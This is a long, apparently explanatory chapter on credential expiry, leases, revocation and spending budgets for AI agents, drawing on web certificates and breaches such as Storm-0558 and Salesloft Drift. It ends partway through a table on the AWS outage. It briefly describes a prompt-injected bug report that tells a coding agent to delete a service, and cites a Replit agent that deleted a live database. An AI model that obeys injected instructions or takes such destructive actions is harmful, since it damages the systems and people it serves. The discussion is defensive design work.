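
The coding agent's thirty-minute limit was the developer's guess. A longer lease gives a thief more time, while a shorter one requires more renewals, each of which takes somebody's attention or at least a message. The best length depends on both drawbacks and on how often the check at renewal catches a permission that should end. The example calculation below uses invented figures because few companies know the real ones.

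### A formula for the length

Suppose a permission lasts T hours and the issuer makes a check before each renewal. At a random moment something goes wrong, for instance because a thief copies the credential or the program gets stuck in a loop. On average this happens halfway through a window, so T/2 remains until the next check. With probability p the check catches the problem and the issuer refuses to renew. Otherwise the permission runs for another full window, and the next check again has probability p of catching the problem. The average number of missed checks is (1 − p)/p, so the mean exposure is

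T/2 + T(1 − p)/p = T(1/p − 1/2)

With perfect checks, a thirty-minute lease has a mean exposure of 15 minutes. This rises to 45 minutes if each check has an even chance of catching the problem, and to 4 hours 45 minutes if the chance is one in ten. If renewal is automatic, as with the script that requested a new lease for the coding agent every half hour, the chance is zero and the exposure continues indefinitely.

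If each renewal costs c, renewals cost c/T an hour. If problems start at a rate of λ an hour and each does harm h for every hour it lasts, the expected harm per hour is λh times the mean exposure. The total cost per hour is

c/T + λhT(1/p − 1/2)

A longer window lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, which gives a best length of

T* = √(c / (λh(1/p − 1/2)))

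Suppose a renewal takes thirty seconds of attention from someone whose time costs $60 an hour, so c is $0.50. A problem starts once every 1,000 hours, so λ is 0.001, and it does $1,000 of harm an hour. If every check catches the problem, the best length is √(0.50/0.50), or one hour. If each check has only a 50% chance of catching it, the best length is √(0.50/1.50), or about 35 minutes. The table shows what other lengths would cost.

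| Window | Renewals, per hour | Total per hour, p = 1 | Total per hour, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $6.00 | $6.04 | $6.13 |
| 30 minutes | $1.00 | $1.25 | $1.75 |
| 1 hour | $0.50 | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| 2 hours | $0.25 | $1.25 | $3.25 |
| 8 hours | $0.06 | $4.06 | $12.06 |

A rough estimate of the best window length is good enough, because a window twice or half that length costs only 25% more. Errors in estimating the harm also have a limited effect, because the best length varies inversely with the square root of the harm. If the harm is 100 times greater than estimated, the best window is only a tenth as long. Improving the check saves more than fine-tuning the length. At p = 0.5, cutting the window from an hour to the ideal 35 minutes lowers the total from $2.00 to $1.73, while keeping the hour and making the check perfect lowers it to $1.00.

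### Where the formula misleads

The formula assumes that every check has an independent chance of catching the problem, which is often false. Suppose an automated check costs a hundredth of a cent and catches one problem in a hundred. The formula then gives a renewal interval of 3.6 seconds, at a total cost of about 20 cents an hour, a fifth of the cost with a perfect human check. But a check repeated after 3.6 seconds will nearly always give the same result.

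For example, a credential service that checks only whether an employee's account is active will reject a thief with a former employee's credential at the first renewal, but it will never reject a thief with a current employee's credential, however often it checks. The average p doesn't show this difference because it combines problems the check catches immediately with problems it can't catch at all. A company should therefore find out what its check can detect before shortening the window.

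The inputs are also harder to get than those in Gray and Cheriton's formula for the length of a file lease. Gray and Cheriton could count reads and writes on a working computer. A company can measure the resources a renewal uses, but it usually has to estimate how often its credentials leak from the leaks it discovers.

### Fast programs

The formula measures harm by the hour, but a program can do far more in an hour than a person can. A program that makes v requests a second can make v·T requests before a credential that lasts T seconds expires. With a 60-second credential, a person who makes one request a second can make 60, while a program that makes 10,000 a second can make 600,000. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, calls v·T "Velocity Vulnerability" and argues that time limits designed for people fail when an AI agent holds the credential.

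Shortening the window helps only up to a point. If harm is proportional to the number of calls, h is proportional to v, and the best window is inversely proportional to the square root of v. A program 100 times as fast should have a window a tenth as long, but it can still make ten times as many calls in that window.

If the company instead wants each credential to expire before a program can make more than the person's 60 calls, the credential can last at most 0.6 seconds for a program making 100 calls a second and 6 milliseconds for one making 10,000. Gray allowed 100 milliseconds just for disagreement between two clocks, so a 6-millisecond credential might expire before the holder could use it. Limiting the number of calls directly is simpler.

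### A simulation of four ways to end a permission

Parakhin, an engineer at the login company Okta, compares a token to a value in a processor's cache. The cached copy goes out of date when another processor changes the original, and a token goes out of date when the issuer withdraws the permission. Processor designers have several methods for handling outdated copies, and Parakhin applies four of them to tokens.

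In the main scenario, one sales agent makes 100 calls per tick, a unit of simulated time that can stand for any length of real time. The issuer cancels the agent's credential at the start, and the simulation counts the calls the agent still makes.

| Method | What ends the agent's access | Arithmetic | Unauthorised calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | A cancellation message that takes 5 ticks to arrive | 100 × 5 | 500 |
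| Lease | Expiry after 60 ticks | 100 × 60 | 6,000 |
| Lazy | A check of the credential every 23 ticks | 100 × (1 + 23) | 2,400 |
| Count limit | The need for a new credential after 50 calls | 50 | 50 |

Parakhin ran each method ten times, and each method's total was the same in every run. Parakhin points out that nothing in this scenario is random, so the totals follow from the arithmetic in the table. The match shows that the simulator multiplies correctly, but it is not evidence about real agents. The prediction for the lazy method is also questionable, because it allows one tick for the network although the scenario specifies five. Using five ticks would give 2,800.

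The headline result, a 120-fold reduction compared with the lease, is just 6,000 divided by 50. A budget of 6,000 calls would have done no better than the lease. The count limit has an advantage because it doesn't depend on the agent's speed. If the agent made 1,000 calls per tick, the lease would allow 60,000 calls, but the count limit would still allow 50.

The count limit also makes an honest agent renew its credentials more often. At 100 calls per tick, the agent uses up its budget twice per tick, so it needs 120 credentials in the time one lease would have lasted. The limit reduces unauthorised calls by a factor of 120 but increases renewals by the same factor. If a renewal takes as long as one tick, Parakhin puts the overhead at 2% for a budget of 50 and 10% for a budget of 10.

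The limit of 50 also applies only after the issuer has cancelled the credential. If nobody has noticed a theft, the issuer may keep granting new budgets. By the same reasoning as for hours, a budget of n calls with an imperfect check at each renewal then has a mean exposure of n(1/p − 1/2) calls. If renewal is automatic, the exposure again has no limit.

In a second scenario, five agents start behaving strangely at tick 50 and make bursts of 12 calls per tick, and a monitoring program detects this and cancels their credentials. On average, the count limit allowed 16.0 unauthorised calls and the lease allowed 2,950.8, which Parakhin reports as a 184-fold reduction. But the lease lasted 3,000 ticks and the simulation only 300, so the lease never expired, and the comparison is in effect between a count limit and a permission with no end. The lazy method, which checked every 10 ticks, allowed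 10.8 calls, fewer than the count limit, while the eager method allowed 108.0.

### Limiting both time and number

A count limit works badly for slow agents. Parakhin's third scenario has ten agents at a bank, each with a 50% chance of acting in any tick. Each agent had a budget of 60 calls, which at that rate lasts about 120 ticks, the same as the lease. The eager method allowed an average of 14.9 unauthorised calls, the lease 29.9, the count limit 32.3 and the lazy method 35.3.

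A call budget with no time limit can last much longer. A thief who uses a fifty-call permission once a week can keep it for almost a year, and a forgotten permission with calls left never expires. Parakhin concludes that agents making more than about ten calls a second should not hold credentials with a time limit, but does not derive that threshold or simulate a time limit and a call budget together.

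If a program can make up to v calls a second, a permission that ends after n calls or T seconds, whichever comes first, allows at most the smaller of n and v·T calls. With limits of 50 calls and 60 seconds, the count limit applies first if the program makes more than about 0.83 calls a second, and the time limit applies first otherwise. Using both limits is always at least as strict as using either alone, so it is better to add a count to the time limit than to replace the time limit with a count. For example, the coding agent's lease could allow three deployments of checkout before 14:30, which leaves room for a correction or two but stops an agent that keeps deploying in a loop.

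The verifier has to keep the count of uses. In Parakhin's simulation, the agent keeps its own count and asks for a new credential when the count reaches zero, but a thief with a copy of the credential would ignore that count. Enforcing the limit takes more than a clock, because the verifier has to remember every earlier use, including uses at other verifiers.

### Spending budgets

The same problem arises when an agent spends money, and an error in the record matters more there. *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a way to let an agent make several purchases without asking a person each time. It is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the IETF, and the IETF has not endorsed it.

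In Schrock's design, a signed permission specifies the agent's total budget, the actions it may spend the money on and an expiry date. A shared database records how much of the budget is left, because the number in the signed permission stays the same however much the agent spends.

The database tracks how much money the agent has reserved and spent, and the rest of the budget is available. Before a purchase, the agent reserves the amount. The database checks that the permission is still valid, that enough money is left and that the agent has not already used the operation number. Just before the order goes to the seller, the database checks again and moves the amount from reserved to spent. Afterwards, it records whether the purchase succeeded. The following example starts with Schrock's sample budget of $2,500.

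| Event | Reserved | Spent | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent receives the permission | $0 | $0 | $2,500 |
| It reserves $600 for a printer | $600 | $0 | $1,900 |
| The order goes out, and the seller confirms it | $0 | $600 | $1,900 |
| It reserves $400 for paper | $400 | $600 | $1,500 |
| The order goes out, but the connection fails before any reply | $0 | $1,000 | $1,500 |
| It reserves $300 for ink | $300 | $1,000 | $1,200 |
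| The agent crashes before ordering, and the reservation times out | $0 | $1,000 | $1,500 |

The paper may or may not be on its way. Schrock's rule is to treat the $400 as spent unless the system can prove that the order never went out. If the database returned the money after the failed connection, the agent could order the paper again and receive it twice. The rule can waste part of the budget, but Schrock considers that safer than paying twice. The database does return the $300 for ink, because it can confirm that the agent never placed that order.

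After a permission expires, the system can't send new orders, but it can still record the results of orders it already sent. For example, if an order goes out one second before the permission expires, the system can record its result an hour later.

### Parallel copies of an agent

Companies often run several copies of an agent to get through work faster. Suppose five copies share Schrock's $2,500 permission and each keeps its own record of spending. Each copy can then spend the full amount, for a total of $12,500. Comparing the records at the end of the day would reveal the overspending only after the money was gone.

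Even a shared database can allow overspending if it checks the balance in one step and deducts the purchase in another. With $500 left, two copies might both read the balance before either deduction, then each make a $400 purchase, spending $800 in total. The database has to check and deduct in a single step that no other request can interrupt, called an atomic operation. If a company can't provide a shared database, Schrock's draft requires it either to restrict the permission to one copy or to describe the budget as a limit per copy.

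The same record prevents the coordinating agent from delegating more than its budget. In the holiday example, it could otherwise give four sub-agents $1,500 each out of a budget of $5,000. Schrock's design subtracts each sub-agent's budget from the coordinating agent's balance before the sub-agent can use it. After three grants, $500 is left, so the database refuses the fourth.

Unlike an expiry date, a budget of this kind depends on a working database, and if the database is down, the agent cannot buy anything. The design has also had little testing. Schrock's team has written a prototype that lacks some of the features the draft requires, and nobody else has implemented the design.

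### Licences for AI chips

If only one device can use a permission, that device can keep the count. Proposals to license AI chips rely on this. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) builds on an idea from two earlier groups of researchers, in which a regulator signs a licence that lets one chip run for a set number of clock cycles. The chip stops when it has used them up, even if it has been smuggled. Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last almost eight days on a chip that runs at 1.5 billion cycles a second. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that refusing to renew is the only reliable way to switch a chip off remotely, because the chip's owner could block a signal that told it to stop. Like other counted permissions with no end date, these licences can be stockpiled. Petrie suggests that regulators require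 proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more.

In 2024 Petrie thought that an update to existing chips' built-in software might let them support such licences within a year. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie warned that sophisticated physical attacks might defeat that version, and proposed building thousands of small circuits, each with its own allowance, into every new chip. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Ansari rates both the metering and the off-switches as still needing research and development. Ansari considers the main objection to remote shut-off political, since many governments would not accept another country's power to disable their chips. The US Congress has moved towards a milder measure, the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have location tracking or inventory monitoring, according to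 Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress had not passed the Act when that article was written.

### One token per action

The smallest budget is a single action. *Transaction-Bound Authorization Tokens for Software and AI Agents (SPT-Txn)* (Coetzee, 2026), another individual Internet-Draft, proposes tokens that each allow one stated action and expire within seconds.

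Before acting, the agent declares which tool it will use, with what settings and on what target. For the coding agent, this might be the deployment tool, version 4.2 and the checkout service. The issuer computes a short digest of the declaration and puts it in the token. The deployment system then computes a digest of the agent's actual request and refuses the request if the two digests differ. It also checks that the agent holds the right private key and has not used the token before.

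This protects against an agent that changes its plan after receiving the token. Suppose a bug report contains hidden instructions to delete the checkout service, and the agent follows them. Its token covers only installing version 4.2, so the deployment system rejects the deletion. An ordinary thirty-minute token for everything on checkout would have allowed it.

Comparing digests works only if the issuer and the verifier read every request the same way. For example, a request might name its target twice, first as search and then as checkout. If the issuer used the first name and the verifier used the second, an attacker might get approval for search and change checkout. Coetzee considers such mismatches the most likely serious risk in the design. The draft therefore rejects ambiguous requests and requires both sides to use the same code to prepare requests for the digest.

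Using a separate token for every action requires a request to the issuer each time, which would slow an agent that reads thousands of records. Single-use tokens make more sense for rare, serious actions such as deployments and payments. Like tokens that allow several actions, they need a shared record of use. If two copies of the deployment system keep separate lists of used tokens, somebody could use the same token once with each.

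The protection also depends on when the agent reads the malicious bug report. If it reads the report before declaring its action, it can declare the deletion and ask for a matching token. Coetzee accepts that the design does nothing against an agent that has permission for a harmful action and carries it out exactly as declared. The issuer has to recognise the harm and refuse to sign.

### When one action does all the harm

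A limit on the number of actions treats them as interchangeable, which they seldom are. Parakhin acknowledges that an attacker could pick the most damaging calls the budget allows. Parakhin's example of the danger is an AI coding agent at Replit that deleted a live database. Deleting a database can take a single command, so a limit of fifty calls would probably not have prevented the deletion.

The formula for the best length gives the wrong answer here too. Suppose the first unauthorised action does all the harm, at a cost of D, and nothing after it makes matters worse. The total cost per hour is then

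c/T + λD

The second term no longer contains T, so a shorter window adds renewals without reducing the harm. A smaller budget also adds renewals without reducing the harm, until the budget reaches zero. A short window now helps only against a thief who finds the credential late.

A company could give actions different weights, so that reading a record uses one unit of the budget and deleting one uses forty. A spending budget already does this for purchases, since a $600 printer uses more of it than a $20 box of pens. But most actions don't have a price, so someone would have to set the weights before knowing what the agent might do. If nobody can reverse an action, any weight that fits within the budget lets the agent do it once, which is enough to cause all the harm. The company has to leave that action out of the permission's scope or make the agent ask for it separately.

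## Expiry compared with revocation

At 14:05 the developer notices that the checkout fix is faulty. The coding agent's lease runs until 14:30, and the agent could deploy the faulty version to every customer before then, so the developer can't wait for the lease to expire. Revoking the lease could end it immediately, but only if the revocation reaches the deployment system before the agent's next request.

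To revoke permissions, the issuer can publish a list of cancelled ones, answer a query each time somebody uses a permission, or send a message to every verifier. Websites are probably the best test of whether revocation works, because they have used lists and queries at enormous scale for decades.

A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to a domain name. A certificate authority issues the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the domain. The authority is the issuer, the website is the holder and the browser is the verifier. The website keeps the matching private key secret. Anyone who steals that key and can intercept a visitor's connection can pose as the site until the certificate expires or the browser starts rejecting it.

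### Lists, queries and messages

A certificate revocation list names the unexpired certificates that an authority has cancelled and gives the date of the next list. The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate authorities and browser makers, sets the rules for publishing these lists. Its *Ballot SC063v4* (2023) requires an authority to publish a new list within 24 hours of recording a revocation. Even if nothing changes, the authority must publish one every seven days, or every four if any of its certificates lack an address for online queries.

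A browser may be using an old revocation list. If it fetches a list on Monday morning that is valid until Friday, and the authority revokes a certificate that afternoon, the browser may keep accepting the certificate until Friday.

Browsers can avoid this delay by using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to ask the authority whether a certificate has been revoked while the page loads. But many pages load content from several domains, so the browser may have to wait for dozens of answers. If an answer never comes, the browser has to either refuse to open a site that is probably fine or ignore the failure. Browsers have mostly ignored it. An attacker who can intercept a visitor's connection can usually also block the query, so the check tends to fail during an attack.

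Queries also tell the authority which sites people visit. According to *SC-63*, a background paper to the 2023 ballot, several browsers made no online checks by default for this reason. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that issues free certificates, ended its OCSP service on 6 August 2025 and now publishes revocation information only as lists. In *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, Aas (2025) gives privacy as the main reason. Let's Encrypt deliberately kept no record of the queries, but Aas notes that an authority could keep such records by accident or because a court ordered it to. The service was also a burden to run because it received about 340 billion requests a month at its peak.

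Expiry made the shutdown easier. Let's Encrypt had stopped putting the service's address in new certificates more than 90 days before the service closed, so every certificate that contained the address had expired by then. Google's certificate authority also planned to drop online checks. Google Trust Services' *October 2025* (2025) reports that the authority postponed the change to 1 May 2026 because some customers needed more time.

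Sending a message to every verifier is fast and doesn't reveal anyone's browsing, but the issuer has to know who every recipient is, and each one has to be reachable. Parakhin notes that if the issuer waits for every recipient to confirm a cancellation, a single offline agent can stall the process. If the issuer doesn't wait, that agent may keep using a cancelled permission.

The revocation itself can also come late. Certificate authorities have long had to revoke certain faulty certificates within 24 hours, but the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) acknowledges that revocation is often late, even when everyone knows which certificates must be revoked.

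### Rivest's proposal

In *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?* (1998), the MIT cryptographer Ronald Rivest proposed doing without the lists. He starts by arguing that the verifier should decide how recent the evidence must be, because the verifier suffers if the evidence is wrong. For example, an electronic badge-checker at the door of a sensitive room may require proof of employment that is at most a day old. If the company publishes its list of cancelled badges weekly, the badge-checker can't get proof that recent.

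Rivest proposes that the holder fetch the evidence. The verifier replies that everything must be at most a day old and keeps no record of the request while the holder is away. The simplest fresh evidence is a newly issued certificate. An employee whom the company fired yesterday can't get one, so nobody has to notify the verifier.

Rivest also objects that an ordinary certificate is good until its end date only if it hasn't been revoked, so the verifier always has to check. Guaranteeing the certificate until its end date would remove the need to check, but an issuer might be tempted to make it last too long. Rivest suggests putting two end times in each certificate. The issuer guarantees the certificate until the earlier time and only expects it to stay good until the later one.

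The coding agent's lease could work this way, with a guarantee until 14:10 and a final end at 14:30. At 14:25 the deployment system might still let the agent read checkout's logs, since little could go wrong, but require a newer lease before it deployed anything. The drawback of a guarantee is that the issuer can't revoke the lease during those first ten minutes, so the developer who noticed the fault at 14:05 would have to wait until 14:10.

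Rivest's scheme moves much of the work of revocation to the certificate holder instead of removing it. Someone must be online to issue fresh certificates, though he cites designs in which a separate online service revalidates old ones. McDaniel and Rubin (2001), in *A response to “can we eliminate certificate revocation lists?”*, examine his objections to revocation lists and argue that lists are the most efficient method in some settings.

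Rivest acknowledges that stolen keys need separate treatment, and proposes that the owner of a stolen key sign a note declaring it invalid. An agency would collect these notes and issue "certificates of health" for keys with no reported problems, and a verifier could demand a recent certificate. This is a status query made by the key holder instead of the verifier, and it can't detect a theft that nobody has noticed.

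Shortening a certificate's life limits the damage from a stolen private key only if the site creates a new key at renewal. A website sends its certificate to every visitor, so if the renewed certificate uses the same key, the thief can download it and keep impersonating the site.

### Web certificates get shorter

When the CA/Browser Forum's rules first took effect in 2012, a certificate could last 60 months. The limit fell to 39 months, then to 825 days in 2018, and later to 398 days. In 2025, a ballot proposed by Apple cut it to 47 days in stages. Twenty-five certificate authorities voted for the ballot, none against, and five abstained. All four browser makers that voted (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) supported it. Browser makers are demanding fresher evidence on behalf of the people who rely on it, which is roughly what Rivest wanted.

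The ballot also limits how long an authority may reuse an earlier check that the applicant controls the domain. Otherwise an authority could issue fresh certificates from an old check, and the short end dates would mean little. In the worst case, the authority issues a certificate on the last day it may reuse a check, so the check's greatest possible age is the sum of the two limits. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* give the dates:

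| Certificates issued from | Longest life | Longest reuse of a domain check | Oldest check behind a valid certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days | 796 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days | 400 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days | 200 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days | 57 days |

The 200-day limit is the one in force in October 2026.

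The ballot's main argument is that a certificate describes the facts on the day it is issued and becomes less reliable after that. For example, a company may let a domain name lapse, and a stranger may buy it. The company's old certificate still works, so it could pose as the new owner. The new owner may not know that the certificate exists, and the company has no reason to report it. The certificate is therefore unlikely to be revoked, but it will still expire. The ballot calls validity periods and their enforcement "incredibly reliable", though it does not estimate how many attacks the shorter periods would prevent.

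Let's Encrypt is shortening its certificate lifetimes ahead of the schedule. Its certificates have lasted 90 days since it began in 2015. According to Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, that was short enough to encourage automated renewal but long enough for people to renew by hand. Ninety days was still the default in October 2026. *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026) schedules the change to 64 days for 10 February 2027, and the last 90-day certificate should expire on 11 May. Let's Encrypt will let the older certificates expire rather than revoke them.

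Let's Encrypt will cut its default certificate lifetime to 45 days on 16 February 2028, according to its *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* (2025). It will also cut the period in which a domain check can be reused from 30 days to ten, and then to seven hours. The maximum age of the check behind a valid certificate will therefore fall from 120 days to 74, and then to just over 45.

A replaced certificate stays valid until it expires, unless it is revoked. Let's Encrypt recommends renewing about two thirds of the way through a certificate's lifetime, which is day 60 for a 90-day certificate. A thief who copies the key on the first day can use it for 90 days, and one who copies it just before renewal can use it for 30, even if the site changes its key when it renews. If thefts are equally likely at any time before renewal, a thief can use the key for 60 days on average. For a 45-day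 certificate, the average is 30 days.

Let's Encrypt also offers certificates that last 160 hours, or just over six days. By the same arithmetic, a thief would have about four and a half days on average. Aas (2025), in *Announcing Six Day and IP Address Certificate Options in 2025*, says these certificates contain no address for online queries or for a revocation list, because revocation "doesn't work very well". McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, announced in January 2026 that anyone could request one. Let's Encrypt had no plan to make them the default, because many sites had not fully automated their renewals. A site that misses a renewal has very little time to notice before its six-day certificate expires and the site goes down.

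The rules allow this because the 2023 ballot removed the requirement to revoke certificates that last ten days or less (seven days since March 2026). The Forum chose ten days because that was the longest a browser could rely on a revocation list or an answer to a query. A ten-day-old list shows only that the certificate was good ten days ago, and a ten-day certificate provides the same assurance without a list. Revocation systems also depend on expiry, because every revocation list has an expiry date.

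More frequent renewals also make people look for an easier way to pass the check. Let's Encrypt has been working on a method in which the domain's owner adds a permanent entry to the domain's public records, and the authority looks for that entry at each renewal, so the owner doesn't have to change anything each time. A new owner who replaces the records will stop the renewals, which is a safeguard. But an owner who has forgotten about the entry will keep approving certificates without deciding to.

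### Long tokens with pushed messages

Microsoft has instead allowed longer-lived access tokens for its office services. A token for Outlook or Teams normally lasts about an hour, but it can last up to 28 hours with continuous access evaluation, a feature of Microsoft's login system, Entra ID. With this feature on, according to Microsoft's documentation, Entra ID notifies the service when an account is deleted or disabled, a password is changed, a second login factor is introduced, an administrator cancels the user's tokens, or the account is found to be at high risk.

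After receiving such a message, the service rejects the token even though it has not expired. The app then returns to the login system, which checks the user again and may refuse to issue a new token. The service can also enforce network location rules itself, because it has each request's source address. Microsoft says a message may take up to 15 minutes to take effect. Apps that can't handle the rejection receive ordinary one-hour tokens instead.

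There are good reasons to prefer this design. An hourly token keeps working until it expires, even if someone has disabled the account, and shortening its lifetime puts more load on the login system. Longer-lived tokens also let people keep working through a short login outage.

How reliable do the messages have to be? Take a change that the login system knows about, such as a disabled account. With one-hour tokens and no messages, the old token lasts another 30 minutes on average. With 28-hour tokens, it lasts at most 15 minutes if the message arrives, and 14 hours (840 minutes) on average if it doesn't. If a fraction q of messages arrive and each takes the full 15 minutes, the mean exposure in minutes is

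15q + 840(1 − q)

This is less than 30 minutes only if q is above about 98%. At 99.9% it is just under 16 minutes, which is clearly better than the hourly token. Microsoft can probably achieve this because it runs both the login system and the services that receive the messages, but an issuer whose tokens go to thousands of unrelated companies probably can't.

The login system also has to send a message about the change. Microsoft warns that some administrator changes, such as removing a user from a group, can take up to a day to take effect. An unnoticed theft triggers no message, but a one-hour token would not help either if the thief can renew it.

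### When to rely on which

Pushed revocation works best when the issuer learns of problems quickly and the verifiers are few, known and nearly always connected. It is also better when renewal needs a person's attention, because a short lease would interrupt someone many times a day to catch a rare problem. Pushed revocation suits the faulty checkout fix because the company has one deployment system and the developer knows at 14:05 that something is wrong.

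Expiry works better when the issuer can't reach every verifier or doesn't know who they are, as with web browsers. It also ends access after changes that nobody will report, such as a lapsed domain name or an employee's move to other work. However, renewal has to take little effort, and the issuer has to check something that might have changed before renewing.

Querying the status server at each use gives the most current answer, provided the verifier refuses access whenever it gets no reply. A bank might accept such refusals for large transfers, but for a service that handles thousands of requests a second, a fault in the status server stops the whole service.

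A lease can be revocable and still have an end date. If the company revokes the agent's lease at 14:05 but the message gets lost, the deployment system will still refuse the lease at 14:30, when it expires. The two methods conflict only when an issuer treats one as a reason to weaken the other, as Microsoft deliberately does when it gives revocable tokens longer lifetimes.

### Cancelling a permission that others have passed on

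Revocation is hardest when the holder has given part of its permission to somebody else. At 14:15 in the earlier example, the deploying agent made a narrower macaroon for a sub-agent that watches checkout's logs. It did this without contacting the credential service, so the service has no record of the sub-agent's permission and can't send the sub-agent a cancellation.

The deployment system could refuse every macaroon that starts with the original identifier. That would stop the deploying agent and all its sub-agents, including any that still had useful work to do. To stop only the log-watcher, the deployment system would need the signature of the log-watcher's macaroon, which only the log-watcher and the deploying agent have. If the deploying agent has crashed, or an attacker controls it, the company may never learn the signature.

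The OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, discussed the problem in a 2025 paper on identity for AI agents. Parakhin quotes the paper as calling revocation "largely unsolved" for chains of this kind, which agents extend and narrow offline. Standards for creating chains of permissions are more developed than standards for revoking them.

In Parakhin's model, the issuer must keep track of the chain of agents. When the issuer cancels an agent's permission, the cancellation passes to that agent's sub-agents and is complete only when all of them have confirmed it. Until then, some may still be acting. Parakhin's main simulation uses a delay of five ticks. If each agent passes the message to the next with that delay, an agent four steps down learns of the cancellation after 20 ticks. At 100 calls a tick, it could have made 2,000 calls by then.

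Delegation can also branch and merge, as Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. A payment agent might have permission from both a flight-booking agent and a hotel-booking agent. If the company cancels the flight-booking agent, the payment agent should keep the rights it received for hotels, and so should any helpers it has given them to. This requires a record of where each right came from.

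Expiry doesn't require such a record. If each child's permission ends no later than its parent's, all permissions derived from the deploying agent's lease expire by 14:30, even if no one knows how many sub-agents hold them. Expiry can't cut off a single misbehaving sub-agent at 14:18, but it limits how long the others can keep permissions they shouldn't have.

### Credentials that outlived their purpose

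In 2020 AI researchers at Microsoft put a link on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so that people could download their image-recognition models. The link contained a storage token. According to Wiz, the security company that found it in June 2023, the token gave full control of a whole storage account instead of one folder of models. The account held 38 terabytes, including backups of two employees' computers and more than 30,000 internal messages. Microsoft disabled the token within two days and said the token had exposed no customer data.

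The original token had a fixed limit of nearly fifteen months. It expired on 5 October 2021, and the next day somebody replaced it with the now notorious token, which had the same excessive scope and would have lasted thirty years, until October 2051. A short limit would have shut out anyone with an old copy of the link, but the researchers wanted the link to work and would presumably have renewed it again. The short limit would have prevented the exposure only if a renewal had made someone check the scope. A token that could only read the models could have lasted until 2051 without doing much harm.

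The case also shows how awkward revocation can be. Wiz noted that Microsoft's storage service kept no record of such tokens. To cancel one, the owner had to replace the key that had signed it, which cancelled every other token signed with that key. Saltzer and Schroeder's user Doe had a similar choice, because he could stop Smith from reading Doe's memory segment only by destroying the segment.

In 2023, Storm-0558, a hacking group that the US government links to China, forged login tokens for Microsoft's email service using a signing key that should already have been retired. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board reported in 2024 that the group had read the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, and had taken about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. But that year it stopped replacing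 such keys by hand, after a replacement contributed to a major outage, and it had no automatic process to take over.

Shorter lifetimes for login tokens would not have helped here, because whoever has the signing key can write any end time into a token. If the email service had enforced a fixed end date on the key, the forged tokens would have been useless in May 2023. This assumes that the group couldn't also have stolen the next key, and neither Microsoft nor the Board could establish how it got the first. The email service also contributed to the breach by accepting a key meant only for consumer accounts for government and business accounts.

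In the Salesloft Drift case, attackers stole working OAuth tokens that were in everyday use. Drift, a chat tool for company websites, held the tokens in its systems to access its customers' accounts at Salesforce, a service that stores sales and support records. Google's threat researchers found that the attackers used the tokens to copy data from 8 August to at least 18 August 2025, and estimated that the theft affected more than 700 organisations. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens.

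A short fixed window could have shortened the ten days if the attackers had lost access to Drift's systems and couldn't collect fresh tokens. But Cloudflare, one of the victims, reported that the attackers exported the text of its support cases in just over three minutes, so even a ten-minute token would have lasted long enough. A daily limit on Drift's access would also have required someone at each customer to approve the tool every morning, which few would have tolerated. A limit on scope did work for Okta, another target, which said that its stolen token failed because Okta accepted requests only from listed network addresses.

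A worm led GitHub to shorten the lifetimes of tokens for npm, its registry of shared JavaScript code. In September 2025 the worm spread through npm by searching the computers of people who installed an infected package. If it found an npm token, it used the token to publish infected versions of that person's own packages. GitHub removed more than 500 of them. New tokens that could publish packages had previously been able to last indefinitely, but from October they lasted seven days by default and 90 at most. In December GitHub cancelled all tokens of an older type that never expired.

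The worm would have spread even with seven-day tokens, since it used each token within moments of finding it. The shorter limit does leave fewer working tokens forgotten in old files for a future worm to find. GitHub recommends storing no npm token at all for packages that a build system publishes automatically. Instead, the build system proves its identity each time and receives a credential that lasts just long enough to publish, so a worm that searches the disk the next day finds no working credential.

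## When expiry stops legitimate work

A permission that expires by default also expires for a holder who still needs it. A company that relies on expiring permissions therefore depends on everything needed to renew them: the issuer, the network, the program that sends the request, and often a database behind the issuer. If any of these fails for longer than a permission lasts, legitimate work stops.

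### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, programs in Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia lost contact with DynamoDB, a database that many of Amazon's other cloud services need. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2025) traces the fault to the software that publishes the database's network addresses. A slow-running copy of that software checked at the start that its list of addresses was newer than the one in use, but by the time it published the list, a second copy had published a newer one. The old list replaced the new one, the second copy then deleted the old list as out of date, and the database had no address left. The same kind of error occurs when a program checks its lease, freezes until the lease has expired, and then writes anyway.

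The outage then spread through leases. A manager program holds a lease on each physical server that runs Amazon customers' virtual machines, and it has to check the server's state every few minutes to keep the lease. These checks need DynamoDB, so they began failing at 23:48 Pacific time and the leases gradually ran out.

Virtual machines that were already running continued to run, because a server needs a lease only for changes, such as shutting a virtual machine down. But Amazon does not start new virtual machines on a server without a lease. Customers who tried to start one got an error about insufficient capacity, although the servers had not failed.

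| Pacific time | Event | Time since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 23:48 | DynamoDB becomes unreachable and lease checks begin to fail | – |
| 02:25 | DynamoDB returns and the managers try to re-establish the leases | 2 h 37 min |
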